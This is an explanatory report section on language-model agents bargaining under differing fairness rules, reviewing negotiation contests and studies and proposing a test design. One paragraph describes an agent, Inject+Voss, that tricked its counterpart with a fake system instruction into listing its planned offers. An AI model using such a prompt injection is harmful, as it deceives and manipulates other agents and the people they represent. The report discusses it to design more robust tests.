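In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), pairs of models play an ultimatum game that can last several turns. Each model starts with a belief about how to treat others, and the paper reports acceptance rates for each pairing of beliefs. The table shows one model's results under different reasoning instructions when both agents are selfless. The payouts are totals over all games, out of a possible 100.

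| Reasoning instruction | Games ending in a deal | Average turns | Proposer's total | Responder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reason step by step | 40% | 4.8 | 17 | 23 |
| Theory of mind, zero order | 10% | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Theory of mind, first order | 80% | 3.0 | 0 | 80 |
| Theory of mind, both | 10% | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |

Theory of mind here means reasoning about what the participants believe and want. Without it, the generous proposer gave everything away and the generous responder took it. With more of this reasoning, the same two agents mostly failed to agree. A likely explanation is that the selfless responder refused offers that left the proposer with nothing, although the totals don't show who refused which offers. The failures may be peculiar to one model, since four of the other models agreed in at least 80 per cent of games under every instruction,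 and each rate seems to come from only ten games.

Still, it suggests that agents could fail even in the 100-token game's pairings with leftover tokens, which look too easy to fail. Selflessness is also not a fairness rule in the sense used so far, because the split it favors depends on the player's role. A selfless proposer wants the responder to have everything, while a selfless responder wants the proposer to have it all.

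*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) is the other study that comes close to this test. It compared how well early models negotiated with copies of themselves and with models from other companies. Claude 2 was excellent at reaching agreement with itself but ranked lower with other models. Chat-bison was last in both settings, though by much less with other models. The ranking from self-play therefore didn't carry over to new partners. But the study didn't measure which division each model treated as fair, so differences in skill, style or ability to follow the game's format could explain the change in ranking.

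### The Concordia contest

The closest thing to a zero-shot coordination benchmark for language model agents is a contest held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Concordia is software for text-based role-play. Each agent writes what it wants to do, and a component called the Game Master decides what happens and tells the players.

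The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submissions, and 25 teams entered a final agent. All the agents ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so better scores reflected better code rather than a larger budget. The teams wrote only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations or query the model before the agent acted.

The organisers built five kinds of scenario and labelled each with the skills they expected it to require.

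| Scenario | What the players do | Skills labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different tastes choose a pub | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Labour action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
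| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Convention following, persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |

The agents met background players the organisers had modelled on common human habits, including naive altruists, stubborn players and those who cooperate only if others do. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the newcomers. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months, but the final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios with background players the agents had never met.

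The average normalised score in the evaluation was 0.426. Smith and colleagues calculated it by placing each raw score $s$ between the lowest and highest scores that were theoretically possible in that scenario:

$$\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The figure of 42.6 per cent is not the rate at which agents cooperated. It also isn't a share of what was attainable with the given partners, because the contest didn't compute the best-response scores that ZSC-Eval uses to measure that.

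A comparison with a simple "rational agent" that served as a baseline is easier to interpret. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, and most of the rest did about as well or worse. On the Elo scale, which estimates how often one player will beat another, the top agent had 1588 points and the baseline 1477. By the usual formula, the top agent would be expected to outscore the baseline about

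$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1588 - 1477)/400}} \approx 65\%$$

of the time. Two months of work by 25 teams had produced a real but modest improvement.

### Where the contest agents lost points

Negotiation, following conventions, persuasion, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them. The organisers had labelled the scenarios before the contest began, so they couldn't have fitted the labels to the results.

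The labels overlap too much for these drops to be direct evidence that agents struggle with unfamiliar norms, since there are eight labels and only five kinds of scenario. Convention following appears only in the reality show, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that made the reality show difficult. The effect of negotiation is somewhat easier to isolate because negotiation appears in two quite different settings. Smith and colleagues also define "convention following" as adopting *shared* norms that emerge as the players interact. An agent could be good at this and still not know what to do when its partner rejects the norm.

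The ranking changed in a final round where the leading agents played each other. The agent that had ranked first with the organisers' background players came last of six on the Elo scale, below the baseline, though it came fourth under three other ranking methods. The winner of the final round had previously ranked fourth.

The winner tried to infer the common ground between the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in mind, which sounds a lot like norm accommodation. The agent that dropped picked whichever of its "expert" personalities was best suited to counter its opponents. Six agents in one tournament can't establish that one approach is better than the other, but the result suggests that a ranking against one set of partners may not hold against another.

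Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been overfitted, meaning that their makers had tuned them to details of the practice scenarios that didn't recur. Other possible causes are the background players, who were all inclined to cooperate in practice while some in the evaluation were not, and a change of model. Participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted their earlier comparisons. A bargaining test that holds back some fairness rules should keep the model and the partners' firmness the same in practice and evaluation, so that a drop in the score can be traced to the new rules.

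### Why "cooperative or not" leaves out the dispute

For this report, the contest's main limitation is how it defines success. Its designers classified the strategies in each scenario as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance. In the formal protocol, an agent's score depends on the proportion of players who end up cooperating with each other. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this approach to avoid having to compare one person's welfare with another's.

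That choice is reasonable for a contest about whether agents can find mutual gains, but it leaves out the problem in which conflicts between fairness rules arise. In the 100-token game, splits that give A 33.3, 50 or 70 tokens all count as cooperative, since both players do better than with no deal. The outcome would be coded the same way whether A had understood B's rule, bullied B into dropping it or never noticed it.

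Labelling each strategy as either cooperative or non-cooperative also works poorly when talks fail. If A insists on division by contribution and B on equal payoffs, neither strategy leads to a deal, so at least one of them has to be labelled non-cooperative. A B who demanded 80 tokens out of greed would get the same label. The contest instead ranked agents by their own returns, in scenarios designed to reward cooperation. Returns show who got more, but ranking by them gives an agent a higher score for getting its own fairness rule accepted than for reaching a compromise.

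In one of the haggling transcripts, the price called fair had little to do with any stated rule. A merchant called Maeve is selling bruised apples. She says she paid two coins each and asks for one and a half. The buyer offers one, and Maeve splits the difference at one and a quarter, which she calls fair. A language model that summarised the transcripts praised Maeve's adaptability and cooperative intent, but it also praised the cooperative intent of Ivy, a merchant who failed to make a deal. The exchange would have been a useful test if Maeve had believed that a fair price must cover the seller's costs, and the buyer had believed that damaged fruit should sell at half price.

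The pub scenario comes closer because it resembles Bach or Stravinsky, with friends choosing between pubs instead of concerts. Smith and colleagues describe it as a tension between individual preference and group coordination without explicit conflict. The evaluator could use it to test norm accommodation by giving one friend a reason to think the group should take turns and another a reason to think it should choose the pub that brings the most total enjoyment.

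The model is also old: Gemma 2 dates from mid-2024, and Google has since released Gemma 4. Smith and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, and they note that it sometimes produced no meaningful output. The low average score is therefore poor evidence of what current models can do.

### Fair and aggressive drivers

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, systematically varied the attitudes of two agents negotiating how to divide the space on a road. Both agents were copies of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One represented all the self-driving cars and the other all the human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road. They reached a deal if their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

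The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a division fair to both sides. They tested every pairing of these instructions at 45 combinations of traffic density, with and without background knowledge about traffic, and ran each case three times. Of the 1,080 trials, 750 (69.4 per cent) ended in agreement. The counts in the table are calculated from that total and the percentages Zhou and colleagues report.

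| Self-driving cars' agent | Human drivers' agent | Agreements in 270 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 83 | 31% |
| Aggressive | Fair | 169 | 63% |
| Fair | Aggressive | 229 | 85% |
| Fair | Fair | 269 | 99.6% |

This layout is close to what a test of fairness rules needs, because it varies both sides' instructions, tries the mixed pairing in both arrangements and reports how often talks fail. It also shows that self-play results can mislead. Fair agents almost always reached agreement with each other, but when a fair agent faced an aggressive one, talks failed 15 or 37 per cent of the time, depending on the arrangement.

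The prompts never define "fair". It could mean half the road each, a share in proportion to the number of vehicles, or more room for human drivers because they need longer gaps. Both agents ran on the same model, so they probably interpreted the word in much the same way, and the 269 agreements out of 270 are consistent with this. The fair agents' prompt also described their side as "generally less aggressive in bargaining", so it changed their firmness as well as their goal. An agreement could therefore mean that the fair agent found a principle both sides accepted, or just that it gave way.

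The gap between 63 and 85 per cent is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The aggressive agent's prompt was harsher in one condition than in the other. When the human drivers' agent was the fair one, its opponent was told to maximise its share "even if this harms" human drivers. When the roles were reversed, the aggressive agent's prompt referred only to reducing the other side's road share. The harsher wording may account for some of the difference.

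The background knowledge may also account for some of it. It included the fact that human drivers need larger safety gaps, which is an argument from need. When a fair agent represented the human drivers against an aggressive opponent, the agreement rate was 54.8 per cent with this knowledge and 70.4 per cent without it. One plausible explanation is that the fair agent used the information to justify a larger claim. If so, the background facts introduced a fairness rule that nobody had put in the prompt. The researchers report the effect but don't test this explanation.

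Other results suggest that clashing rules were not the main cause of failure. When there were equal numbers of human drivers and self-driving cars, equal shares and proportional shares both meant half the road. If agents were disagreeing over which of those two rules to use, these cases should have been the easiest. But they had the lowest agreement rate, 57.5 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when there were more human drivers and 68.5 per cent when there were more self-driving cars. This isn't conclusive, because a rule based on need could still favour the human drivers. However, more than half of all failures came from pairs in which both agents simply tried to get as much as possible.

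### What happened as the talks broke down

Zhou and colleagues also recorded how each agent responded to the other. A confrontational tone did not distinguish successful talks from failed ones. When pressed to change their position, agents pressed back 43 per cent of the time in successful talks and 42 per cent in failed ones. Changes in the agents' claims distinguished the outcomes better. After such a push, agents lowered their claims 52 per cent of the time in successful talks and raised them 67 per cent of the time in failed ones.

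In one failed negotiation, the two agents almost agreed in the first round, when their claims added up to 105 per cent of the road. They then retaliated against each other, and by the fifth round their claims added up to 142 per cent. An agent that mistook a partner's sincere rule for greed might do the same, so an evaluator should record every claim and not just the final result.

In all 330 failed talks, an agent responded to pressure or criticism at least once by claiming more. This happened in only 20 of the 750 successful talks. The researchers caution that failed talks usually ran for all five rounds and so had more chances for this to happen. The same model that played the agents also labelled their attitudes, which adds some uncertainty.

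Failure was also much cheaper than in the token game. If there was no deal, each side received a share in proportion to its number of vehicles, and the value of any outcome shrank by 10 per cent a round. Suppose the density of self-driving cars is 0.6 and that of human drivers 0.2. Without a deal, the road is divided 75:25, and after five rounds those shares are worth

$$0.75 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.49 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.16$$

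The self-driving cars' agent would therefore gain almost nothing by accepting half the road in the first round. The fallback favors an agent that uses a proportional fairness rule, because it gives that agent a proportional share, though with a reduced payoff.

A small change would turn this design into a test of fairness rules. One agent would be told that the right division is equal shares, and the other that it is shares in proportion to the number of vehicles. With the densities above, if the agent for self-driving cars holds the proportional rule and the agent for human drivers holds the equal rule, they claim 75 and 50 per cent of the road, so their claims overlap by 25 per cent of the road. If they exchange rules, they claim 50 and 25 per cent, which leaves a quarter of the road unclaimed. The fallback would have to be neutral, such as nothing for either side.

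### A tournament of instructed negotiators

The largest study in this area, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; later published in *PNAS*), reports on a competition led by MIT researchers. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The competition produced 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each role-play. The agents haggled over a chair and negotiated a rental contract and a job offer. In the last two, they could trade concessions across issues.

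The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being forceful about one's own. One of the researchers rated a sample independently as a check. The team then estimated how each outcome varied with the two ratings:

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Warmth}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Dominance}_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

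Here $Y_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s result in negotiation $j$, and $\beta_1$ shows how the result changes with warmth among agents that are equally dominant.

Warm agents reached more deals and earned more points overall, but they earned fewer points than cold agents in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents did better when they reached a deal but ended in impasse more often. For example, if an impasse earns nothing, a hypothetical warm agent that reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations and gets 45 points from each deal averages 40.5 points per negotiation. A dominant agent that reaches a deal in 70 per cent and gets 55 points from each averages 38.5. An evaluator who compared only completed deals would wrongly rank the dominant agent higher.

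The announcement of the *PNAS* paper (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes an entrant named The Art of the Deal, whose instructions included "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". Other agents routinely walked away from it, and these impasses limited how much it could win. The announcement gives no impasse rate for this agent, so the wider pattern for dominant agents is better evidence.

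This competition provides the hardest part of the test to build, a large and varied population of partners. The instructions came from hundreds of people, so they were probably more diverse than anything a single evaluator would write. But warmth and dominance describe how an agent bargains, and an agent can defend any division warmly or coldly. Two warm agents might still fail to agree if one believes in equal payoffs and the other divides by contribution. The competition can't show how often this happens, because its analysis didn't classify the instructions by fairness rule.

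Someone with access to the instructions could find those that tell an agent to split things equally or to reward the side that contributes more, group them by rule, and compare impasse rates between matching and clashing pairs. There might be too few such instructions. Even if there were enough, the comparison would be weaker than an experiment, since people who write about principles may differ in other ways from those who don't. The same caution applies to the published results, because the researchers didn't assign warmth at random, and skilled negotiators may have written warmer instructions.

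In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, and asking questions was associated with more deals and more joint value. Asking questions is the obvious way for an agent to find out which fairness rule its partner holds, but these agents may have been asking about the other side's priorities on rent or salary, not its idea of a fair deal.

In Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. In the token game both sides get nothing without a deal, which is about as poor as an alternative can be. A rude agent might therefore look better there than in a market where partners can go elsewhere. Giving the partner a few points without a deal in some of the games would show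 whether this happens.

An agent called Inject+Voss tricked its counterpart by sending what looked like a system instruction to list its planned offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. The agent did very well at claiming value. In a fairness test, a partner played by a prompted language model could reveal its minimum in the same way. The tested agent would then concede exactly as much as it had to, and would appear to judge its partner very well without having understood the partner's rule. This is another reason to let code choose the partner's offers and to keep the minimum out of the partner's prompt.

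### Do the models adjust to their partner at all?

Pairing an agent with a partner who concedes very little is a simple way to check whether the agent responds to the other side. An agent that makes the same sequence of offers to every partner will reach agreement only if the sequence happens to include an offer the partner will accept, as with the midpoint agent in the sixty invented games.

Some evidence suggests that models bargain like this. *LLM Rationalis?*, the study that measures rigidity, compared people with four language models in several settings, including six in which one side had more power. People adjusted to the situation and worked out their opponent's position and strategy. The models tended to open at the extremes of the range of possible deals and move toward fixed points, regardless of the context or their bargaining power.

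The models in that study were from 2025 or earlier, and their opponents differed in power but not in their fairness principles. Zhou and colleagues' agents did change their claims in response to pressure, though often in the wrong direction. Neither result shows whether a current model would concede more to a partner with a principled claim to 66.7 tokens than to one who merely asked for 80. Testing this requires both partners to be equally firm and speak in the same style, so that only the principle behind the demand differs.

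## Whether a high score shows good judgement or weakness

An agent that gives every partner whatever it asks for will almost never end a negotiation in impasse. The main objection to a norm accommodation test starts from this fact:

1. An agent scores higher when more of its talks with overlapping claims end in a deal.
2. An agent that always yields gets a deal with nearly every partner, so it scores close to the maximum.
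3. Anyone who learns that an agent yields can take more from it by demanding more.
4. The test may therefore give its best scores to agents that anyone can exploit, and a developer who trains an agent for a high score may be teaching it to give in.

The argument holds only if the evaluator scores the agent solely on its impasse rate, and if partners can learn how the agent behaves and raise their demands. People in a real market can do this, unlike a fixed partner population.

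There is some evidence that language models make concessions without getting much in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had Qwen3-235B play both sides of a car sale with ten terms, such as price, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one side saw a ranked list of what the other cared about. When only the seller saw the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had one. The informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but they often conceded on those priorities without asking for much in exchange. An agent that treated fairness rules this way would recognise B's belief in equal payoffs and simply hand over 66.7 tokens.

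Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues found in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* that a rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. GPT-4o and o3-mini were the hardest to exploit. All these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### The most that two firm agents can earn

Stastny and colleagues set out the mathematical side of the objection in an appendix to their 2021 paper. Let $\pi^w = (\pi_1^w, \pi_2^w)$ be the pair of policies in which both players follow fairness rule $w$, and $\pi^{w'}$ the pair in which both follow $w'$. Assume each pair is an equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Now let player 1 follow $w$ while player 2 follows $w'$.

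Player 1 faces $\pi_2^{w'}$. If it followed $w'$ too, it would earn $V_1(\pi^{w'})$. Because $\pi^{w'}$ is an equilibrium, no other policy earns player 1 more against this partner, and that includes $\pi_1^w$:

$$V_1(\pi_1^w, \pi_2^{w'}) \le V_1(\pi^{w'})$$

Player 2 faces $\pi_1^w$, and because $\pi^w$ is also an equilibrium, the same reasoning gives

$$V_2(\pi_1^w, \pi_2^{w'}) \le V_2(\pi^{w})$$

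Each player therefore earns at most what it would get if both followed the other's rule. In the asymmetric concert game, if player 1 insists on Bach (4, 1) and player 2 on Stravinsky (2, 2), player 1 can earn at most 2 a round and player 2 at most 1.

Stastny and colleagues state a stronger bound, in which each player earns at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two rules. This follows if each player does better under its own rule, because the other's rule then gives the smaller payoff, but it doesn't follow otherwise. Suppose player 1 holds out for Stravinsky and player 2 for Bach, and change the game so that this mismatch gives payoffs of (3, 0) instead of (0, 0). Both concerts are still equilibria, but player 1 earns 3, which is more than the 2 that the stronger bound allows. This exception matters little here, since players who each prefer the other's rule can easily resolve their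 disagreement.

Suppose both agents in the 100-token game state their claims at the same time and get nothing if the claims overlap. If A divides by contribution and B wants equal payoffs, the bound is 66.7 points for A and 30 for B.

Actual results can be much worse than the bound. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in certain repeated games, each fairness rule has an optimal policy that switches permanently to punishment after any deviation. Two agents with such policies end up punishing each other if their rules differ, and from then on neither earns more than it could have secured against an opponent trying to harm it. A self-play test would not reveal this, because two such agents with the same rule cooperate perfectly.

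### Why flexibility rewards a rigid partner

Suppose A adopts B's rule whenever B refuses to change it. A then earns 66.7 points, which is its bound and the most it can get from this partner. B also earns 66.7, which is 36.7 more than it would have earned under A's rule, so B's designer has a reason to make it rigid. The flexible algorithm amTFT($\mathcal{W}$) has this weakness, since it ends up following a rigid partner's rule whenever that rule is in its own set.

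Designers of language model agents can easily act on this incentive. Liang and Xu point out that delay costs a company the same whoever negotiates for it, but the company can choose how patient to make the agent it deploys.

Compromise carries the same risk to a smaller degree. If A and B settle at the midpoint of their claims, A gets 51.7 tokens and the payoffs are 103.3 for A and 48.3 for B, above the bound for both. This is possible because neither has stuck to its rule. But B gets 48.3 points when A accepts the midpoint, and would get only 30 under A's own rule. B therefore has a reason to demand equal payoffs whether or not it believes in them.

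This is the trade-off between robustness and exploitability. A policy that does better than the bound with partners who hold other rules is no longer an equilibrium policy for its own rule. "Exploitable" here includes much sensible behaviour, such as any compromise that leaves the partner better off than the agent's own rule would. The result shows that no agent can be both fully protected and fully flexible, but the test has to determine whether a particular agent concedes too much.

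### Partners who change principles with the seat

One way to test whether a high score shows good judgement or weakness is to add an opportunistic partner that argues for whichever fairness rule gives it more. It argues for contribution and claims 70 tokens when it plays as A, but argues for equal payoffs and claims 66.7 when it plays as B. In any single game it looks like a sincere partner, so the tested agent has to play it at least once in each seat and be able to remember the first game.

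| Partner | Claim as A | Claim as B | Both games | Left for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, equal payoffs | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Sincere, contribution | 70 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Opportunistic | 70 | 66.7 | 136.7 | 63.3 |

A sincere partner's claims add up to 100 tokens over the two games, because its rule gives seat A the same number whoever sits there. An agent that yields to such a partner in both games keeps half of all the tokens. If it yields to the opportunist in both games, it keeps fewer than a third, although it could detect the problem by adding the opportunist's two claims and seeing that they total more than 100.

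However, a partner who switches principles may be sincere. In the experiments by Babcock and others, people's honest views of fairness leaned towards their own side. An agent that broke off talks at the first inconsistency would often fail to reach agreement with such people. A better response is to point out the switch and ask the partner to apply one rule to both games.

Another control is the partner in seat B who wants 80 tokens, a demand that no impartial rule supports. But refusing unprincipled demands protects an agent in seat A more than one in seat B. Impartial rules based on payoffs give B at most 66.7 tokens, whereas the utilitarian rule gives A all 100. An agent in seat B that accepted every principled demand could therefore end up with nothing, so it needs to limit how much it concedes as well as recognise which demands are principled.

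*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) presents an algorithm that can both adapt to an opponent and protect itself from exploitation when they play repeatedly. It searches among strategies suited to different classes of opponent, and switches to a policy that enforces a fair solution if it detects evidence of exploitation. But someone still has to specify which solution is fair, and A and B disagree about that.

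### Concessions that don't pay the partner

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a limit that works even when the two sides disagree about fairness: an agent should accept less than its fair share only if its partner also gets less than the agent thinks is fair for the partner. In his example, two players get 12 points each if they cooperate and 8 each if they don't. The first thinks (12, 12) is fair, but the second thinks (11, 13) is. Accepting (11, 13) would reward the second player for having a skewed idea of fairness. If the first player accepts (10, 11) instead, both still do better than 8, but the second gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to the even split.

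The drawback is that the players lose 3 of the 24 points they could have had. Stuart Armstrong replied with a version that wastes less, in which each player gets what the *other* player considers fair for it. In the token game, A gets the 66.7 points that B's rule allows it and B gets the 30 that A's rule allows, which are the two bounds derived above.

An objection to Armstrong's version is that a player's claim no longer affects its own payoff. It gains nothing by exaggerating, but it could hurt the other side without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version lowers the partner's payoff more the further an outcome is from the agent's idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this with a "fair set" for each player, the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, and picks a Pareto-optimal point from the outcomes in both sets. In one example, the partner must lose 0.1 points for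 every point by which the player falls short of its own claim. The table applies that penalty to the token game.

| How the dispute ends | A's points | B's points | Tokens unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Each side applies the 0.1 penalty | 62.2 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Each gets what the other thinks fair for it | 66.7 | 30 | 36.7 |
| Midpoint of the claims | 103.3 | 48.3 | 0 |
| A yields | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
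| B yields | 140 | 30 | 0 |

With complete protection against exploitation, both sides lose more than a third of the points they would get at the midpoint, even without the penalty. A developer might reasonably accept some exploitability to avoid that loss.

An agent can also protect itself without leaving tokens unused by refusing at random. If A accepts B's demand for 66.7 tokens at most 45 per cent of the time, B averages no more than 30 points and gains nothing by insisting. But A's talks with this partner then fail at least 55 per cent of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the impasse rate would give A a bad score, even though A refuses deliberately to protect itself.

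*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a way to recover some of the waste. Two programs that can read each other's code each have a default strategy and a proposal for an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise they play their defaults. Two agents that would otherwise leave 36.7 tokens unused could share them if both proposed the same split. They may disagree about those tokens too, and Armstrong notes that negotiating over such improvements makes blackmail possible. Language model agents also can't normally inspect each other's code, so each would have to trust the other's description of its default.

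### What a good result looks like

An evaluator can identify an agent that yields by reporting its own payoff next to the impasse rate, as long as some of the partners would have settled for less than they asked. The evaluator therefore has to compare results across partners. The table is for an agent that favours equal tokens. The agent plays in seat A with every partner except the opportunist, with whom it plays in both seats.

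| Partner | An agent that always yields | An agent with good judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, claims 66.7 but would take 50 | Keeps 33.3 | Keeps clearly more than 33.3, with few impasses |
| Sincere, claims 66.7 and never moves | Keeps 33.3 | Usually keeps 33.3, after finding out that the partner won't move |
| Opportunistic, over two games | Keeps 63.3 | Resists once it has seen both claims |
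| Claims 80 without a principle | Keeps 20 | Refuses more often, or for longer, than it refuses the claim to 66.7 |

When comparing a principled demand with an unprincipled one, the evaluator should use equally firm partners. The evaluator should also exclude impasses with the last two partners from the main impasse rate. Walking away from an opportunist leaves the agent with fewer tokens in that game, but it may be the right policy if others are watching.

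When there are several goods to divide, the evaluator can also look at individual offers. Cosentino and colleagues measure how far each new offer moves towards what the agent believes its partner wants, and whether that offer gains the agent something on its own priorities. An agent that gives up blue tokens is trading if it asks for ordinary ones in return, but yielding if it does this turn after turn and asks for nothing, even if it describes the partner's rule perfectly.

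### Judgement or general ability?

A better score might also come from general ability. A more capable model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, remembers earlier offers better and writes clearer proposals. These could all reduce impasses even if the model doesn't understand its partners' fairness rules.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026, a machine learning conference), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how capability affects bargaining. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, negotiated treaties or chose projects for a shared budget. They measured capability mainly by the models' LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer. More capable agents raised the total gain, but they also took more from weaker agents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range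 of today's leading models. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered did not reliably help, and more capability did not always help when competition was intense.

Capability can distort the score in two ways. A strong agent may reach more deals because it is competent, and a weak one may look accommodating because stronger partners take advantage of it. The evaluator can reduce the second problem by running all the partners on the same model. Adding a partner that makes the same claim just as firmly but gives no reason can help with the first. Suppose one agent fails in 40 per cent of its talks with a principled partner and 45 per cent with the partner that gives no reason, while a stronger agent fails in 10 and 15 per cent. The stronger agent is better at closing deals, but hearing the principle lowers both agents' failure rates by the same 5 points.

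The study's measure of exploitation would need to change for this purpose. An earlier version of the study, a Princeton senior thesis also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compares what strong agents take with the Nash solution in two of its three games. By that standard, if A sincerely divides the tokens by contribution and keeps 70, it counts as taking 20 too many, even if B agrees that A earned them.

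Liang and Xu found that when models from different companies negotiated, the division could depend more on which company made a model than on how capable the model was. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise argues that better general capabilities will not guarantee fair results.

### What the people represented would accept

An agent negotiates with someone else's money, and that person may not want it to accept a stranger's idea of fairness. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various decisions were when made by a person and when made by a language model on a person's behalf. To measure shared norms rather than private opinions, they paid participants extra for matching the most common answer.

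In the British experiment, a person or a model divided £10 and the recipient had no say. Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in both cases. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model chose them.

In the American experiment, the recipient could refuse the offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Participants did not judge a refusal significantly less appropriate when a model made it on someone's behalf. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if the offer came from a model. The researchers suggest that people dislike a model being generous at the expense of the person it works for.

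These results give some support to an agent that holds firm, since people seem to accept that a model may turn down a deal on its owner's behalf. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants judged one-off games as observers and did not instruct an agent of their own. Nobody had earned the money, so participants had no strong reason to favour a fairness rule other than equal shares. Ratings were also slightly less favourable for a model that refused the very lowest offers, although the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

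In the token game, owners could disagree about whether their agent had been too generous. If A leaves B 66.7 tokens, the result is even in points, but an owner who counts tokens would see that the agent gave away two thirds of them. The evaluator should therefore run some games in which the owner sets a limit, such as "never accept fewer than 50 tokens". If the partner won't take less than 66.7, the correct result is then impasse, and a deal counts as a failure. In other games, the owner can say that any deal is better than none.

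### When holding firm is right

The owner's fairness rule may be better than the partner's. If A's owner worked longer and produced 70 of the tokens, A gives up a reasonable claim by quickly agreeing to equal payoffs. The test treats several rules as defensible and doesn't decide between them, so a low impasse rate can't show that the deals were just.

An agent can also score well despite frequent refusals. In the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues used to compare people with language models, agents that calculated their offers statistically proposed very self-interested trades, which others often rejected. These agents still collected up to 80 per cent of the available surplus, well above what the people or the language models collected. A rejected trade did not end the bargaining, so the result supports making bold offers more than walking away.

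Reputation matters more for a language model than for most human negotiators, because the same model may bargain for millions of people and anyone can practise against it in private. If it gives in to a certain argument, other people will learn to use that argument.

How firm the agent should be depends on its partners. Suppose it plays A, wants 50 tokens, and faces partners who all claim 66.7. Some are sincere and never lower their claim, while the others are bluffing and accept an even split if the agent refuses. An agent that always yields gets 33.3 tokens. An agent that always refuses gets 50 with a bluffer and nothing with a sincere partner, so it does better on average only if more than two thirds of its partners are bluffing.

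If half of the partners who demand 66.7 tokens are bluffing, the firm agent averages 25 tokens. An agent that could tell bluffers from sincere partners would refuse only the bluffers and average 41.7. Bluffers would also gain nothing from their claim, as they do when an agent always yields. But the agent can't tell from a single demand whether a partner is bluffing, so it needs a second game with the roles swapped or a record of the partner's past behaviour.
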